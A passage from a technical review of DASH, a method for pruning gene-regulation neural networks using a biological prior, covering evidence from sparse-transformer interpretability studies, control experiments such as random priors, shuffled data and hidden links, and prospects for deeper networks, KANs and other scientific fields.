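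In the original network, the average circuit needed 15.0% of the 74,160 values. After Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the rest, it needed between 15.6% and 15.9%. The pruned circuits contained about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. Pruning also considerably improved how well the weights split into separate groups, so a network's weights can look better organized even when its decisions involve just as many values.

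Zhang suggests that pruning a trained network only removes weights from a computation organised around dense connections, whereas training a sparse network can produce a differently organised one. If that is right, DASH may do better than these results suggest, because it makes its largest cut early, so most of its training is on a sparse network. PINN+MP, which prunes only after training, is closer to what Zhang tested.

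### Networks trained to be sparse

The strongest evidence that sparsity can make a network understandable comes from language models that were made sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number kept. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again in a later step, whereas DASH never restores a deleted connection. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, compared with about 1 in 35 for DASH in yeast and 1 in 14 in breast cancer.

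Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation mark circuit has nine connections, and a person can check each step in how it works. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

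Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also worked through three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day.

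Even in such models, most surviving weights don't have a simple explanation yet. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is import or from". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

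By the strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the test in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. So sparse training helps a lot, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still failed. Some of those may have explanations that the test missed because its rules could refer only to nearby words. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does.

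Limiting how many units can be active at once is another way to make a network sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 units in each of the model's main processing layers to be active at a time. A language model described what each unit responds to, then used the description to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the units of a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Limiting the active units in a gene model might show which regulators matter at each moment, but none of the studies discussed here has tried it.

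### A readable circuit can be wrong

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment on simple English stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked easy to understand, but some of them did not accurately reflect what the full model does.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task the model had never learned, which was to predict the word "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Deleting the right parts of the network created this new behaviour. The resulting circuit had about 30 parts and was right more than 95% of the time, while a circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

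In another test, Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences with two people of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those right. These circuits relied on a shortcut that worked only on the examples used in the search.

DASH avoids part of this problem because its pruned network is the model that makes the predictions, rather than an explanation of a larger one. But biologists want to learn about the cell, and a readable network can still misrepresent it.

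### What this means for pruning with a prior

Weight sparsity makes a language model easier to follow partly because its readers want to know how the network's own units interact. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions between those units. In the quotation mark circuit, the units stand for something meaningful. In PHOENIX, the meaningful things are genes, which interact only through unnamed hidden units, so sparse weights don't guarantee few interactions between genes.

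More pruning would help with this. Keeping 1 in 1,000 of the breast cancer model's weights would leave about 13,400, or 11 connections into each hidden unit instead of 814. The drawback that makes sparse language models impractical may matter less here, since gene models are small and DASH's predictions held up well at its current sparsity. It is unknown whether they would stay accurate after such extreme pruning. The choice of links would also matter more, because if the prior omitted a true link, there would be fewer alternative paths to replace it.

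Gao and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can use a sparse model to answer questions. They worked out how one of their models decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and uses two brackets if the average is high enough. From this they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. But they had developed the model themselves, and they were predicting the behaviour of a computer program, which they could check immediately.

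In a comparable test for DASH, biologists would predict which genes change when an experimenter switches a factor on or off, and researchers would check the predictions against measurements. One group could use the pruned network, another the unpruned model with its links ranked by strength, and a third only the motif map. Comparing the first two groups would show whether pruning makes the model more useful to a reader. Comparing the first and third would show whether biologists can learn anything about interventions from the trained network that they couldn't get from the prior.

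## Which checks separate what was learned from what was put in?

A pruned network can match known biology for three reasons: the measurements supported the right links, the prior listed them, or the network's layout favours certain genes regardless of the data. A control changes the measurements, the prior or the layout and leaves the rest of the procedure alone. If the result stays the same, the part that was changed probably wasn't responsible for it. Hossain and colleagues ran some of these controls on DASH, but few that would show what the measurements added.

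| Control | Explanation it can rule out | In the DASH paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-only run (λ = 1) | The prior alone gives the same links | Yes, but mostly at a different sparsity from DASH |
| Run with λ = 0 | The measurements alone give the same links | Only through SparseFlow and IMP, which differ from DASH in other ways |
| Random prior | Any sparse prior works as well | In part: up to 40% of the links moved, in simulation |
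| Repeated training | The links depend on random starting values | In part: the spread of scores, in simulation |
| Shuffled measurements | The same result appears whatever the data | No |
| Equally informative inputs | Some genes look important because of their position | No |
| Hidden links | The network finds only links that the prior lists | No |
| Interventions | The links match a list but don't predict what a change will do | Only as a list of links, in yeast |

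### Random priors

A random prior has the same number of links as the real one, but the links are chosen at random. If a model does as well with the random prior as with the real one, the benefit comes from sparsity rather than biology.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran this test on networks that use pathway databases to predict outcomes such as cancer survival or drug response. In each of the 15 published models they were able to run, they replaced the database's connections with random ones while keeping the number of connections per unit. They trained the real and random versions 20 times each, on different splits of the data. Both versions used settings chosen for the real version, which should have given the real version a slight advantage.

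No model predicted significantly better with its real pathways than with random ones. Three did significantly better with random ones, though only by 0.005 to 0.013 on scales where 1 is a perfect score. To check that these results didn't depend on one particular shuffle, Caranzano and colleagues tried 30 shuffles on five of the models and got similar results. They also varied the sparsity of these five models between 60% and 99%. None predicted significantly better at the database's sparsity than at the best alternative, and two predicted significantly worse.

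The random versions also picked out known disease genes. DeepKEGG predicts whether a cancer will return. Of the 100 inputs that mattered most to its real version, 21 were in a database of tumour-related genes, compared with 20 for its random version. The shuffle changes which genes share a hidden unit, but each input keeps its own name and measurements, so either version can learn that a gene's activity correlates with the cancer's return. A plausible list of disease genes is therefore poor evidence that a network's connections are right.

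Other researchers have found that real connections help. When Fortelny and Bock shuffled the connections of their T cell network, it generally predicted less well. Selby and colleagues cite work by Pedersen and colleagues in which a randomly connected network did clearly worse than P-NET, the prostate cancer network. Caranzano and colleagues also tested P-NET but found no significant difference between the version with real pathways, which scored 0.899, and three random versions, which scored between 0.887 and 0.896. The results may differ because the studies shuffled connections in different ways, and Selby and colleagues consider the existing studies insufficient.

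None of this directly tests DASH. The 15 models have hard masks or similar fixed designs, and Caranzano and colleagues judged them mainly by their predictions about patients or drugs. DASH can keep links that the prior doesn't list, and it is meant to recover true links. So the result makes good predictions a weaker argument for using a prior, but it doesn't settle whether a real prior helps a model find true links.

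In the simulations, the right links did matter for prediction: moving 40% of the prior's links tripled the error of prior-only pruning. Wrong links make this task harder than they make classifying patients. A patient classifier often has one output, and many genes carry overlapping information about it, so almost any sparse selection will include some useful genes. The simulated model has to predict 350 genes, which have fewer than two true regulators each on average.

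A fully random prior would extend this test to the real data. The balanced accuracy of the links would probably fall, but this would show only that copying a wrong prior gives wrong links. The prediction error would be more informative. In breast cancer, SparseFlow predicted as well as DASH even though SparseFlow's links matched the binding data no better than chance, so a random prior might predict equally well there.

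How the links are shuffled also matters. Hossain and colleagues moved links to random pairs of genes, which destroys the information about which genes are regulators. A milder shuffle swaps targets between regulators, so that 1→X and 2→Y become 1→Y and 2→X. This preserves the number of targets per regulator and the number of regulators per gene.

As an invented example, suppose DASH scores 95% with the real prior, 90% with swapped targets and 50% with links moved at random. Of the 45 points above chance, 40 would come from knowing which genes are regulators and how many targets they have, and only 5 from knowing which genes they regulate. The test would also have to shuffle the co-regulation matrix C to match, or part of the real prior would remain.

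### Training the same network again

DASH starts from random weights and random scores, so a link may survive pruning by luck. Retraining from new random values shows which links survive again.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET, which predicts from the DNA changes in a tumour whether prostate cancer has spread. Its developers had published importance scores for its hidden units from a single trained copy. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 50 more copies that differed only in their random starting values and predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a substantial number did not. In two of the six layers, the unit ranked first in the original ranked second in the new copies.

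DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the importance scores of two copies ranged from 0.98 (nearly perfect agreement) to −0.98 (nearly complete reversal). Someone who trained only one copy could not detect this instability. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 such models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly.

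Fortelny and Bock linked this problem to redundancy in 2020. They simulated a small network in which two hidden units had access to the same useful information. Across repeated runs, the two units' importance scores had a correlation of −0.79, so when one was high, the other tended to be low. Either unit was enough, and the random starting weights determined which one the network used.

To remedy this, they used dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Dropout raised the correlation between the two units to 0.99. In the T cell network, 10% dropout raised the median correlation between copies from 0.737 to 0.912, with almost no loss of accuracy.

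Dropout only partly solves the problem. It makes the copies agree by spreading weight over interchangeable units, but it can't show which of those units is active in the cell. It could also cause a new problem with magnitude pruning, because two regulators that share the weight each get a smaller weight and so rank lower.

Hossain and colleagues don't report whether different runs of DASH kept the same links. Two networks can both score 90% and make different mistakes, so it would be more useful to know how many runs kept each gene-to-gene link, for example 19 of 20 or only 6.

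A link that survives in every run may still come from the prior rather than the data. When λ is close to 1, the prior favours much the same links in every run, so the copies could agree closely even if the measurements were meaningless.

### Data with the biology removed

Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested for this problem by training P-NET on two kinds of artificial data.

First, they randomly shuffled the labels showing which of the 1,013 patients had cancer that had spread. The network could no longer predict the outcome for new patients, but the importance scores still agreed from copy to copy. They also had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real data.

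Second, they made all the inputs equally informative by giving every gene a mutation and extra copies in the patients whose cancer had spread, and neither in the others. Any single gene was then enough to predict the outcome perfectly, so differences in importance had to come from the network's layout. Some units still scored consistently higher than others.

With both the real data and the shuffled labels, a unit's importance score closely correlated with its position in the network. Units tended to score higher if they could receive information from more of the network, or if they lay on more of the shortest paths through it. P-NET already adjusts its scores for each unit's number of direct connections, but this didn't remove the effect.

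To correct for position, Esser-Skala and Fortelny put the scores from real and shuffled labels on the same scale, then subtracted each unit's average score with shuffled labels from its average score with real ones. For example, a gene that scored 5 with real labels and 4 with shuffled labels would get a corrected score of 1. A gene that scored 3 and 0.5 would get 2.5 and move ahead of it.

After this correction, the gene AR still had a clearly positive score. It encodes the receptor for male hormones, which have a well-established role in prostate cancer. TP53's corrected score was negative, so its position in the network was enough to explain its high original score. TP53 may still be important in prostate cancer, but its high score in P-NET isn't evidence of that.

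The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on four types of cancer, correlations between cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 for the original importance scores and from −0.02 to 0.47 for the corrected ones. A similar correction might show why heme signalling ranked highly for both breast cancer and bone marrow in the DASH paper.

Fortelny and Bock introduced the equally informative inputs in a 2020 study and also found that known biology can appear in a network with the wrong connections. Before correction, networks with shuffled connections identified known regulators of T cell signalling about as well as the real network did. After correction, the real network was among the best, and the shuffled networks that matched it had connections unusually similar to the real ones.

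In the DASH paper's pathway analysis, Hossain and colleagues shuffled the influence scores after training, so that test can't replace these controls. To find out what came from the measurements, they would have to shuffle the measurements before training.

DASH's data have no patient labels to shuffle, but researchers could swap the measurements between genes, as Glass and colleagues did with PANDA, so that gene A's activity over time appears under gene B's name. P, C and the reference network would stay the same. The model could still learn to predict the curves, but the data would no longer show which named genes affect which.

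This test could help explain DASH's 9-point lead over prior-only pruning on the yeast binding data. If DASH kept the lead with swapped measurements, the cause would be something other than information about the genes, such as the extra rounds of pruning. If the lead disappeared at the same sparsity, the measurements would be the cause.

One version of the test would give every gene the same curve, so that all inputs were equally informative. Every regulator would then predict every target equally well, and if one still stood out, the cause would be the prior, the network's layout or chance.

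### Hidden links

The controls so far test whether the measurements contributed anything. Researchers can test whether a method can discover links by removing some known links from the prior and checking whether they still appear in the pruned network.

In this invented example, 100 regulators and 1,000 genes make 100,000 possible links. The prior lists 2,000 links, and separate experiments have confirmed 1,000 of them. We remove 200 of the confirmed links from the prior, then train and prune the model.

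The prior now omits 98,200 pairs, including the 200 hidden links. Suppose the pruned network links 10% of these pairs. If it chose them at random, we would expect it to include about 20 of the hidden links, give or take about 4. Finding 23 would therefore be no evidence of discovery, but 60 would be far more than chance could explain.

Another possible explanation, besides luck, is that the hidden links come mostly from regulators that the network connects to many genes. If the network links these regulators to 15% of their unlisted genes, we would expect it to find 30 of the hidden links rather than 20.

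The prior can also reveal hidden links indirectly, through the unlisted paths that arise when regulators share hidden units. Running prior-only pruning with the same links hidden, and the same number of connections left, would show how often this happens. Suppose it finds 45:

| Comparison | Hidden links found or expected | DASH's lead |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | 60 of 200 | |
| Chance, all unlisted pairs | 20 of 200 | 40 |
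| Chance, same regulators | 30 of 200 | 30 |
| Prior-only pruning | 45 of 200 | 15 |

Only the last 15 would be evidence that the measurements helped. Even that difference could be luck, so we would repeat the test with other sets of hidden links.

The choice of links to hide also affects the result. The example hides only confirmed links because many links in a motif map are false, and failing to recover a false link isn't a mistake. Each gene should keep at least one listed regulator, since DASH can otherwise cut the gene off early. If C comes from the same table as P, as in the simulations, researchers need to rebuild C without the hidden links.

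Hossain and colleagues have already done most of the work needed to test whether a model recovers true links missing from its prior. They moved 20% and 40% of the links in the simulated prior, which removed 118 and 236 true links. If they kept the trained models, they would only need to count how many of these links the models recovered and compare that with the count from prior-only pruning. Nordenstorm and colleagues did the reverse test with LEMBAS by planting false links.

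Selby and colleagues note that few studies have used networks of this kind to discover new relationships. One exception is PathExpSurv, a model that predicts patient survival. Its developers first trained it with only the connections from a pathway database, then added all the others and trained it again. Added connections that remain strong after the second round may point to genes missing from the database's pathways.

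### Switching genes on and off

A model can match a list of links by copying a similar list. Predicting what happens when an experimenter switches off a gene is harder because it requires the direction and strength of each effect, which a prior of 0s and 1s doesn't contain.

Suppose the prior lists a link from regulator 1 to gene X and another from X to gene Z. A biologist could guess from these links that switching off regulator 1 will affect both genes. A trained model might predict that X will fall by half within an hour and that Z will then rise by a tenth. If measurements confirmed this, the prediction could not have come from the list alone.

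An intervention can also separate causes from correlations. If regulators 1 and 3 always rise and fall together, a model can predict X from either of them, even if only regulator 1 affects X. If the model relies on regulator 3, switching that regulator off would expose the mistake, because the model would predict a change in X that doesn't happen.

Researchers can first test interventions inside a model. *Deciphering gene regulation from gene expression dynamics using deep neural network* (2018) does this for the gap genes, which help divide the early fruit fly embryo into regions. When the researchers blocked the effect of the protein Gt on the gene *kni* in their trained network, the predicted area of *kni* activity spread towards the Gt area, which implies that Gt suppresses *kni* in the model. They repeated this for every link between the genes and compared the resulting map with one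 that other scientists inferred from many experiments.

They also found that they could block redundant links before training and still get a network that reproduced the pattern, so more than one map fitted the data. Blocking links in a model shows which map that model uses, but finding out which one the embryo uses requires intervening in the embryo.

The DASH paper's pathway analysis also perturbed only the model. Hossain and colleagues used the real interventions in yeast only as a list of links. For a stronger test, researchers could raise the same transcription factor in the model as in the yeast experiments and compare the predicted curves with the measured ones.

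To predict the effect of deleting a gene, the model would have to hold that gene's activity at zero throughout, because deletion is permanent. Changing only the gene's starting activity, as in the pathway analysis, would not be enough.

Most genes don't respond to most interventions, so predicting no change is right for most genes. A fair test would compare the pruned model with that prediction, with the unpruned model, and with a simple rule that only the targets listed in the prior change. It would also separately score the genes that did respond. Success would support the model as a whole more than any single link, because an effect that passes through a third gene can look like a direct one.

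### A protocol

A researcher could run these checks in the following order:

1. **Set aside the test data.** Choose a reference network that doesn't share its source with the prior and, if possible, measurements from real interventions. Don't use either to choose λ or the sparsity.
2. **Score the prior itself.** Compare it with the reference, counting only the pairs of genes that the reference experiments covered.
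3. **Run DASH, prior-only pruning and λ = 0.** Use the same pruning schedule for all three, and compare them with the same number of connections left.
4. **Repeat each run with about 20 sets of random starting values.** Record how often each gene-to-gene link survives.
5. **Swap the targets in the prior.** Tune λ again. If validation error still favours a high λ, it is a poor guide to whether the prior is right.
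6. **Swap the measurements between genes before training.** Subtract the resulting link and pathway scores from the original ones.
7. **Hide a tenth of the confirmed links.** Compare how many DASH recovers with the number expected for the same regulators and with the number from prior-only pruning. Repeat with other sets of hidden links.
8. **Predict the interventions.** Record the predictions of the pruned model, the unpruned model and the simple rules before looking at the measurements.

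## Can it work in deeper networks and outside gene regulation?

Hossain and colleagues tested DASH only on two-layer networks that model gene activity. They propose a formula for deeper networks and suggest trying the method in physics and materials science, but they report no experiments on either. The formula has gaps that someone would need to fill before using it. Applying DASH in another field looks easier than extending it to deeper networks, if the field has named quantities and a reliable table of links between them.

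### The formula for more layers

The deeper version starts from the same idea as the two-layer one: the product of all the layers' score tables should resemble the prior matrix P. DASH would fix the scores of every layer except one, then solve for that layer:

Ω = (1 − λ)·Ŵ + λ·|PInvL(A)·P·PInvR(B)|

Here A is the product of the score tables of all later layers, and B is the product for all earlier layers. The two pseudo-inverses undo the effect of those layers, which leaves the part of P that this layer should account for. The last layer has no A and the first has no B, so a three-layer network would use

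- Ω₃ = (1 − λ₃)·Ŵ₃ + λ₃·|P·PInvR(Ω₂Ω₁)|
- Ω₂ = (1 − λ₂)·Ŵ₂ + λ₂·|PInvL(Ω₃)·P·PInvR(Ω₁)|
- Ω₁ = (1 − λ₁)·Ŵ₁ + λ₁·|PInvL(Ω₃Ω₂)·P|

This version doesn't use the co-regulation matrix C, so nothing encourages regulators that act together to share hidden units.

The formulas are circular, because each layer's new scores depend on the new scores of the others. Hossain and colleagues start with the last layer but don't explain which scores to use for the other layers, and this choice can determine whether the scores settle. Take three connections in a row, each with a score of 0.5, and let P = 1 and every λ = 1. If we update one connection at a time, starting with the last, its score becomes 4, the product becomes 1, and the scores stay there. If we update all three at once from their old values, each score becomes 4 and the product is 64. In the next round, each becomes 1/16 and the product is about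 0.0002, and the swings keep growing.

With the pseudo-inverses that Hossain and colleagues define, all three formulas also require the hidden layers to have equal numbers of units, and no more units than there are inputs or outputs. A more general pseudo-inverse would remove this restriction.

### What gets harder with depth

P describes only the two ends of a path, and a deeper network has many more paths between them. A link can take 40 paths through one hidden layer of 40 units, 1,600 through two such layers, and 64,000 through three. All of these paths can give the same product, so the random starting scores decide more of the outcome. The number of unlisted paths also grows. If each unit keeps two connections to the next hidden layer, every added layer doubles the number of paths, so a deeper network has to be sparser to give an equally sparse map of links.

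The prior's signal can also fade. Suppose a network has two inputs, two outputs and two units in every hidden layer, and P links input 1 to output 1 and input 2 to output 2. In each earlier layer, the connections along these two routes score 2 and the cross-connections score 1. With λ = 1, the formula gives the last layer these scores:

| Layers in the network | Score of a correct connection | Score of a cross-connection |
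|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

As in the two-layer example, taking absolute values stops negative scores from cancelling the unwanted paths. This does more harm in a deeper network, where those negative scores must be relatively larger. Each added layer shrinks the gap between the two scores to a third of its size, so at a lower λ a small difference in the learned weights could reverse their order.

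Activation functions cause a different problem. Suppose an input x feeds one hidden unit with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of −1, and both feed the output with a weight of 1. Both units use ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the absolute value of x, but multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that x doesn't affect the output.

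*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for a particular input to a ReLU network, we can drop the units that output zero, and the product of the remaining weights gives the exact relationship near that input. A different input may activate different units and give a different product. One table of links therefore can't summarise how strongly each input variable affects each output, but if no path connects a variable to an output, the model is still guaranteed not to use it for that output.

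This problem already exists with two layers, and DASH handled it in the test on an ordinary network with ELU activations. With more layers, it can occur in more places. Researchers could find out how much it matters with little extra work by adding a hidden layer in the 350-gene simulation and keeping everything else the same.

Many scientific models may not need the extra layers. Hossain and colleagues point out that experts prefer small networks so they can follow the flow of information, and that two layers can in principle approximate a very wide range of functions. But that result doesn't limit how many hidden units the network might need.

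### Convolution and attention

DASH assumes that a weight belongs to particular paths between inputs and outputs. Convolution, which is common in image models, breaks this assumption by reusing weights across the image. If a 3 × 3 filter slides over an image of 32 × 32 pixels, each of its nine weights acts at about 1,000 positions, so pruning can't delete a weight for one pair of pixels and keep it for another.

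Attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words, has no fixed weight for a pair of positions. The model uses the words themselves to calculate how strongly one influences another, so the influence changes with every sentence. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that input-output relationships are harder to project onto the layers of both designs.

Convolution might still suit a different kind of prior. If a physical law is the same everywhere on a grid, the prior could list which neighbouring positions matter instead of listing individual pairs. Using such a prior would require a new pruning score.

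### What another field needs

A field needs four things before pruning with a prior makes sense:

1. Each input and output means the same thing in every example.
2. Experts have a table of which inputs affect which outputs.
3. They have good reason to believe that only a few of the possible links are real.
4. They can check the links against evidence that didn't go into the table.

A surviving connection has no fixed meaning without the first condition. Without the third, pruning would delete real links even with perfect data. Agreement with the prior proves little without the fourth.

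| Field | Stable names | Table of links | Few true links | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | Yes | Yes, but unreliable for humans | Yes | Partly |
| Physics | Usually | Often, from equations | Depends on the system | Usually, by experiment |
| Materials science | For recipes and properties, but not individual atoms | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, by making new samples |
| Images | Not for pixels | No | Unknown | No |
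| Language | Not for positions in a text | No | Unknown | No |

### Physics and materials science

Physics has well-tested equations that give the direction, strength and mathematical form of the links between quantities, but a table of 0s and 1s records only which links exist. A loss term like the one in PHOENIX can use the equations directly. Some physical knowledge doesn't fit in P at all. Conservation of energy, for example, restricts how quantities change together without specifying which input affects which output.

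Physicists have tried combining pruning with domain knowledge in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). Each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve to its input, instead of multiplying it by a weight as in an ordinary network. A scientist can plot this curve and try to replace it with a familiar function such as a sine or a square. *KAN 2.0* (2024) describes software that lets users divide a network into modules and remove the connections between them, much like a hard mask. The software can also remove inputs that contribute little to the output.

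Users can also test a disputed connection. In one example, a KAN learned the formula for the mass of a fast-moving object from simulated data. Its inputs included two quantities physicists often use, β (speed as a fraction of the speed of light) and γ, which is calculated from β. The trained network used both. When the researchers deleted the connection from γ and retrained, the test error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. When they restored the network and deleted the connection from β instead, the error was only 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. Keeping γ was the right choice, since the mass is γ times the mass at rest.

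DASH never trains the network with and without a disputed link to compare the errors. Doing this for every possible link in a gene network would take far too long, but researchers could do it for a few links on which the prior and the weights disagree. It would work only if the data were good enough for the errors to differ, and they barely differed in breast cancer.

Another example in *KAN 2.0* shows how a trusted prior can mislead. The task was to predict one component of the stress in a stretched material from nine numbers, F₁₁ to F₃₃, that describe its deformation. For small deformations, a standard linear law gives the stress as 0.42(F₁₂ + F₂₁). The simulated material actually followed

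stress = 0.42(F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃)

The two formulas nearly agree for small deformations, because F₁₁ and F₂₂ are then close to 1 and F₁₃ and F₂₃ are close to 0. The researchers built the linear law into a KAN, added spare connections, then trained and pruned it. This produced the linear law with a few small corrections and an error of 7 × 10⁻³, only slightly below the linear law's 10⁻². A KAN that started from random values recovered the true formula almost exactly, with an error of 6 × 10⁻⁹.

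The researchers suspect that the linear law trapped the training near a poor solution, but they warn against assuming the same would happen in larger networks. DASH doesn't set the starting weights, so it could avoid this trap. But even a law that has stood for decades can give a wrong prior matrix outside the conditions in which people tested it. A matrix based on the linear law would list only two of the six inputs that matter, and DASH might delete the other four before training showed that they were needed.

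The example also casts doubt on the third condition, because six of nine possible links is not sparse, and another stress component in the same material depends on all nine inputs. Predicting a material's hardness from its recipe may raise the same problem, since many ingredients and processing steps can affect hardness together. If the inputs are the positions of individual atoms, they also lack stable names, because atom 17 in one sample has no counterpart in the next.

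Pure mathematics may suit the approach better in one respect, because a proof can settle whether a link is real. In *KAN* (2024), Liu and colleagues predicted a property of mathematical knots from 17 other named properties. A small network using only the three most important properties was 78.2% accurate. Mathematicians had already used machine learning on this problem to find and prove a theorem, so Liu and colleagues had a known result to compare with.

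KANs are still readable only when small, as *KAN 2.0* acknowledges. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two measures of interpretability got worse as the curves became more flexible, even when the models predicted equally well. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), formulas taken from KANs were much more complex than those from other methods, and how compact they were depended heavily on settings such as pruning strength.

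In *Multi-Exit Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) note that deeper KANs can be hard to train and interpret, and that scientists often can't tell in advance how many layers they need. Multi-exit KANs make a prediction at every layer, which can reveal that a shallow network is enough. Before anyone tries to extend DASH, a similar test could show whether a gene model needs more than two layers.

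### Images and language

No expert could list which pixels should affect the answer "dog", because a pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a face in the next. Similarly, the fifth word of a text differs from one text to the next. Gao and colleagues had no table of links to start from, so they had to search for the circuits in their sparse language models.

People can still guide the pruning of an image model by watching what it does. ViNNPruner, a program by Schlegel, Schiegg and Keim (2022), shows which weights an automatic method has deleted and lets users mark more for deletion. Users can also see how each part of the network responds to a picture, restore parts they removed and return to an earlier step. In an image classifier, Schlegel and colleagues removed whole groups of units that seemed to extract little information, without reducing its accuracy.

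This is knowledge about the network rather than about what the pictures show. Schlegel and colleagues wanted smaller and faster networks, and they do not report testing whether users understood the pruned ones better. DASH's cuts are permanent, so letting users undo them would be a useful addition.

Another approach is to convert the pixels into named concepts first. In one of Ciravegna and colleagues' experiments, an image network detects 108 visual features of birds, such as bill shape, and a second network uses them to identify 200 species. The second network has stable inputs and outputs, and a field guide could supply its prior matrix. DASH could then prune the second network, but the first would remain just as hard to interpret.

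Ciravegna and colleagues used the sizes of the weights, rather than such a table, to determine which connections to keep. They required named inputs and chose how strictly to prune. After training, they rounded the inputs and outputs to true or false and combined the cases into a logical rule. For example, one network's rule for deciding whether a handwritten digit is even was that it is not a one, three, five, seven or nine.

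They also predicted whether intensive care patients would die within 28 days. One type of network removed the input concepts with the weakest connections. Another limited every unit to a few incoming connections, with a suggested range of two to nine.

| | Weak inputs removed | Few connections per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy of its rules | 71.8% | 49.5% |
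| Agreement between rules and network | 88.4% | 51.6% |
| Consistency of the concepts in the rules across runs | 71.4% | 27.6% |

The second network predicted almost as well as the first, but its rules described its behavior poorly. Limiting the connections at every unit made each unit simple enough to explain, but it did not make the explanation of the whole network accurate.

Even the better type of network produced rules that a doctor should doubt. One sample rule predicted death for older stroke patients without atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Another, from a network trained to imitate a different model on the same data, predicted death for stroke patients with atrial fibrillation. Both rules are short and use familiar terms, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions about atrial fibrillation from them.

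### Follow-ups since 2024

DASH seems to have few, if any, published follow-ups. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found only two papers with similar wording, and neither applies or extends the method. In *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026), which prunes language models, "domain knowledge" means what the model has already learned about subjects such as medicine. A wider search might find applications of the method under a different name.

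In the other paper, *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026), "domains" are different sources of images. The method favours weights that training pushes in the same direction for every source and deletes those pushed in different directions. It uses no outside table of links. Biologists could still borrow the idea by checking whether data from different laboratories push a gene-to-gene link in the same direction, which would give DASH evidence about the link from the measurements rather than the prior.
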